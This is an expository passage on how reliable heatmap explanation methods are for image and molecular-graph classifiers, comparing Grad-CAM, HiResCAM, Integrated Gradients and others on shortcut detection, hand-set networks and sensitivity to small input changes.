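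| Activations | Logit | Grad-CAM | Sum | HiResCAM | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| (1, 3) | 2 | (1, 3) | 4 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | (0, 2) | 2 | (0, 0) | 0 |

Checking the total exposes Grad-CAM's error in the last two rows but not in the first, where the activations are equal. Averaging can also hide evidence against a class. With weights of (3, −1) and activations of (1, 1), HiResCAM returns (3, −1), but Grad-CAM again returns (1, 1) and marks the second position as evidence for the class.

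Draelos and Carin proved that, for networks with a single fully connected layer after the last convolutional layer, HiResCAM shows exactly the locations that raise the score. The logit of such a network is a weighted sum of the activations plus a bias, and HiResCAM adds up the terms of that sum at each position. Before any clipping, its values therefore add up to the logit minus the bias.

Many networks average each activation map over all positions before the final layer. Every position in a map then has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients, as Grad-CAM does, changes nothing, and the two methods give the same heatmap. Standard ResNets are built this way, as is the DenseNet-121 that Chapagai and colleagues trained on chest X-rays. For these networks, the unseen-strip result is no reason to distrust Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer.

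If several layers follow the convolutional ones, neither method has a guarantee. The masked VGG16 has three fully connected layers, and HiResCAM scored 0.0 on it simply because the gradient at the blocked grid positions is always 0. For the same reason, HiResCAM's maps are blank over the bottom 61% of the picture, although only the bottom 24% cannot influence the score. The pixels in between can influence it through the large patches that the upper grid positions respond to, but HiResCAM draws that influence higher up, at the grid cells' own positions. Even a map that is exact for the grid can therefore be misleading about which pixels matter.

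A more recent analysis measures the cost of averaging. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, treat a method's weights as a prediction of how the score responds to small changes in the activations. For a change ΔA, the error of this prediction is at most

‖G − W‖ · ‖ΔA‖,

where G contains the gradients and W the method's weights. In the two-position example, G is (2, 0) and Grad-CAM's W is (1, 1). If the second activation falls by 1, these weights predict that the logit falls by 1, but it doesn't move. HiResCAM uses G itself, so its error for small changes is 0.

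Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues then propose a method that keeps only the strongest spatial patterns in the gradient and combines several layers. On brain scans, the peak of its map fell on the tumour 71% more often than the peak of HiResCAM's map. But the method can't improve on HiResCAM in the error described above, because HiResCAM already reduces that error to 0 at any single layer.

People may prefer the less accurate map. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for a network to which their proof applies. For most classes, the workers judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with outlines of the objects (31.8% against 29.1%). On chest CT scans, however, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall as a network's evidence for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted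 the lungs.

These comparisons cover convolutional networks. HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM in the deletion test that Poolpol and colleagues ran on breast MRI scans, but their network was a transformer, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

### A strange map that was right

Draelos and Carin argue that overlap with the object should never count as evidence that an explanation is correct, since a network may recognise a train by its tracks. For example, Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a horse classifier whose heatmaps highlighted a copyright tag. These heatmaps would have scored badly on overlap with the horse, and a viewer might have blamed the heatmap method. But pasting the tag onto a car confirmed that the heatmaps were right. This evidence is independent of the heatmaps because it comes from the classifier's response to the tag.

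The photographs came from a public competition, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the organisers and participants had overlooked the tags for many years. The test pictures contained the same tags as the training pictures, so high accuracy gave them no reason to look.

One heatmap can reveal such a fault, but not how common it is. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore computed heatmaps for the whole set of horse pictures and used a program to group similar ones. The groups revealed four strategies: the classifier relied on a horse and rider, on hurdles and other riding equipment, on the tag in upright pictures, or on the tag in wide ones.

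The same grouping uncovered a shortcut in the deep network that had seemed sound on horses. That network accepts only square pictures, so others need padding at the edges. In aeroplane pictures, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as evidence for "aeroplane". Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye and missed this, probably because a bright border is easier to notice across a cluster of maps than in a single one.

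### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The missed padding raises the question of whether heatmaps reliably reveal faults that people aren't looking for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this on networks with planted shortcuts, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dog breeds. They planted each shortcut by adding a hospital tag or vertical stripes to the training pictures of one class, or by blurring the background.

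They first checked that each network had learned its shortcut. They took pictures that lacked the signal and that the network did not assign to the chosen class, added the signal, and recorded how often the network switched its answer to that class. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

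They then used structural similarity (SSIM) to compare heatmaps from four methods (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation) in three situations.

| Situation | What they compared | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The user knows the signal | The faulty network's map of a picture with the signal, and a map of the signal alone | The methods detected tags and stripes but did less well on blur |
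| The user doesn't know the signal | The faulty and the normal network's maps of a picture without the signal | No method revealed the fault conclusively |
| False alarm | The normal and the faulty network's maps of a picture with the signal | The methods could suggest a shortcut in the normal network |

The failure with unknown signals comes partly from the choice of pictures. If a picture has no tag, even a perfect heatmap can't highlight one. The horse pictures did contain their tags, so someone browsing the maps had a chance of noticing them without already suspecting a problem. A developer who looks only at clean pictures has no such chance, and usually has no normal copy of the network for comparison.

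The false alarms are a more serious problem for the methods. They are consistent with Clark and colleagues' finding that attribution methods highlight a watermark whether or not the network has learned to use it. But they don't prove that the maps were wrong, because a tag that changes fewer than 10% of a network's answers could still change its score, and a faithful map of the score would highlight the tag.

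Blur is also difficult because a heatmap shows where the evidence is, but not which property of that place matters. If the map highlights the background, the network may be using the sharpness, colour or objects there, and the map looks the same in each case.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions with SmoothGrad heatmaps, another kind of explanation or none, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use. Only one group received a warning about possible shortcuts. Without the warning, no explanation helped people detect that the model relied on one. Heatmaps didn't help with the warning either. The only explanation that did was a method that measures how strongly the model responds to a concept the user names, and it worked only for visible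 signals.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may be effective against unknown shortcuts. It also notes that the field has no agreed way to compare explanation methods and proposes a score for this task.

For visible signals, Adebayo and colleagues advise users to compute heatmaps on pictures that contain the suspected signal, for the class associated with it. But a user who already suspects a signal can add it to some pictures and count how many answers change, as the researchers did to check their own networks. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend such direct tests. A heatmap is more useful earlier, when it can suggest what to test.

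### Networks with hand-set weights

A planted shortcut leaves some doubt, because the network may have learned other things as well. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) removed this doubt in *WOMBAT* by setting every weight in their networks by hand. Their 14 networks recognise chemical motifs, which are particular arrangements of atoms, in molecules encoded as graphs. Atoms are points, bonds are links, and every layer passes messages between neighbouring atoms. Each network outputs 1 if its motif is present and 0 if it is absent. The researchers tested each network on more than five million molecules that lacked its motif, as well as on molecules that contained it, and found no errors.

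A heatmap of a molecule gives each atom an attribution. The researchers called a map perfect if every atom of the motif ranked above every other atom. For 11 of the 14 networks, Integrated Gradients produced perfect maps for every molecule tested, using a baseline in which all the atoms' features are 0. The table shows the exceptions and two more networks that the researchers built to study failures.

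| Network | Perfect maps from Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | 7,621 of 7,660 |
| Pattern 5 | 29 of 31 |
| Pattern 4 | 964 of 1,137 |
| Pattern 12, rewritten to mislead the method | 7.6% |
| Fluorine and carbonyl detector | 0 of 9,999 |

Matuszek and colleagues traced the failures on Patterns 4 and 5 to the path that Integrated Gradients follows from the baseline. In one molecule with Pattern 5, fading out a carbon atom outside the motif leaves the output at 1 as long as all the other atoms are at full strength. But when every atom is at 98% strength, the output is close to its threshold, and the carbon raises the output. Integrated Gradients passes through this state and credits the carbon, which therefore ranks above some of the motif's atoms.

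A score with two inputs shows the same effect:

f = min(1, a + ab).

If a is 1, the score is 1 whatever b is, and if a is 0, the score is 0. So b never affects the score when each input is either fully present or fully absent, and its Shapley value is 0. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs have the same strength t, and b affects the score until t + t² reaches 1, at t = 0.618. Integrated Gradients gives b the integral of t from 0 to 0.618, which is 0.191, and gives a the remaining 0.809. The total is correct. Because the ranking is also correct, the test for molecules would give this map a perfect score even though almost a fifth of the credit goes to the wrong input.

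Whether 0.191 is an error depends on the question. It correctly describes how the score builds up as both inputs fade in together. But no real molecule has atoms at 60% strength, and a chemist would want to know what happens if an atom is absent. The same thing can happen with images, because a path from a black picture to a photograph passes through dimmed versions of the photograph.

The rewritten network for Pattern 12 exploits this weakness. The original uses one layer and gets a perfect map for all 9,999 molecules. The new version has six layers, and the extra ones pass signals through neighbouring atoms without changing the decision for any real molecule. When atoms are faded, however, the neighbours do affect the output, and the attribution spreads to them. Integrated Gradients depends only on the function a network computes, and the two networks' functions differ along the path even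 though they match on real molecules.

Attribution fails for the fluorine and carbonyl detector, which looks for a fluorine atom attached to another atom and for a carbon atom with a double bond to oxygen. The network happens to represent oxygen by a row of zeros, which is identical to the baseline, so oxygen receives no attribution, just as black pixels receive none against a black baseline. The atom attached to the fluorine also receives too little attribution, because its presence matters rather than its type, and setting its features to 0 doesn't remove it from the graph.

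On the 14 networks, plain gradients and Gradient × Input gave every atom 0, because the output is flat once the motif is present. Shapley values approximated from random samples ranked the atoms well on average but made more small mistakes than Integrated Gradients, especially for large motifs. Using more samples improved the results. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, which were designed for graphs, did no better than chance on most motifs.

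Matuszek and colleagues warn against using these results to rank heatmap methods. Their networks show that a failure can occur and why, but not how often it occurs in trained networks.

### Small changes to the input

Two nearly identical pictures that a classifier treats in the same way should arguably have similar heatmaps, but they don't always. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe a method by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou that imperceptibly changes a picture so that its heatmap changes but its predicted label doesn't. Poolpol and colleagues cite similar findings by Zhang and colleagues and by Dombrowski and colleagues as a reason for caution in medical imaging. People can alter heatmaps on purpose by changing either the picture or the network.

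An unstable map is not necessarily a wrong one, because the instability may come from the model. If a picture changes by a small amount h, its gradient changes by approximately

∇f(x + h) − ∇f(x) ≈ H h,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how strongly the score curves. If the curvature is large, the gradient can change completely while the score hardly moves. For example, let the score depend on one pixel:

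f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x).

| Pixel value | Score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 0.00314 | 0.00314 | −9 |

The change is invisible and the score is almost the same, but the gradient map switches from strongly positive to strongly negative. Both gradients are correct, since the score rises at one point and falls at the other. Integrated Gradients changes by only 0.00314 for any fixed baseline, because the single pixel's attribution must equal the score's difference from the baseline. SmoothGrad gives a value near 1 at both points if its noise is wide enough to cover many ripples.

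A user who finds such an instability can remove the highlighted region from both pictures and compare the effects. If the score falls by the same amount in both but the attributions for that region differ, the map does not reliably show how much the region contributes to the score. If the effects also differ, the map may accurately reflect a fragile model.

Conversely, a small change can alter the decision but not the map. When Nie and colleagues altered a panda image so that the classifier labelled it "busby", the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed, because that method mostly ignores the class. But a correct map can also stay nearly the same when the decision changes, for example if the dog's muzzle in the three-region picture fades from 21% to 19% strength.

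| Muzzle strength | Constant | A | B | C | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 0.3 | 0 | 0.21 | −0.5 | 0.01 | dog |
| 19% | 0.3 | 0 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.01 | cat |

The two maps would look the same on a screen, and both are exactly right. The evidence was so evenly balanced that a small change reversed the decision, and only the total, including the constant, shows the reversal.
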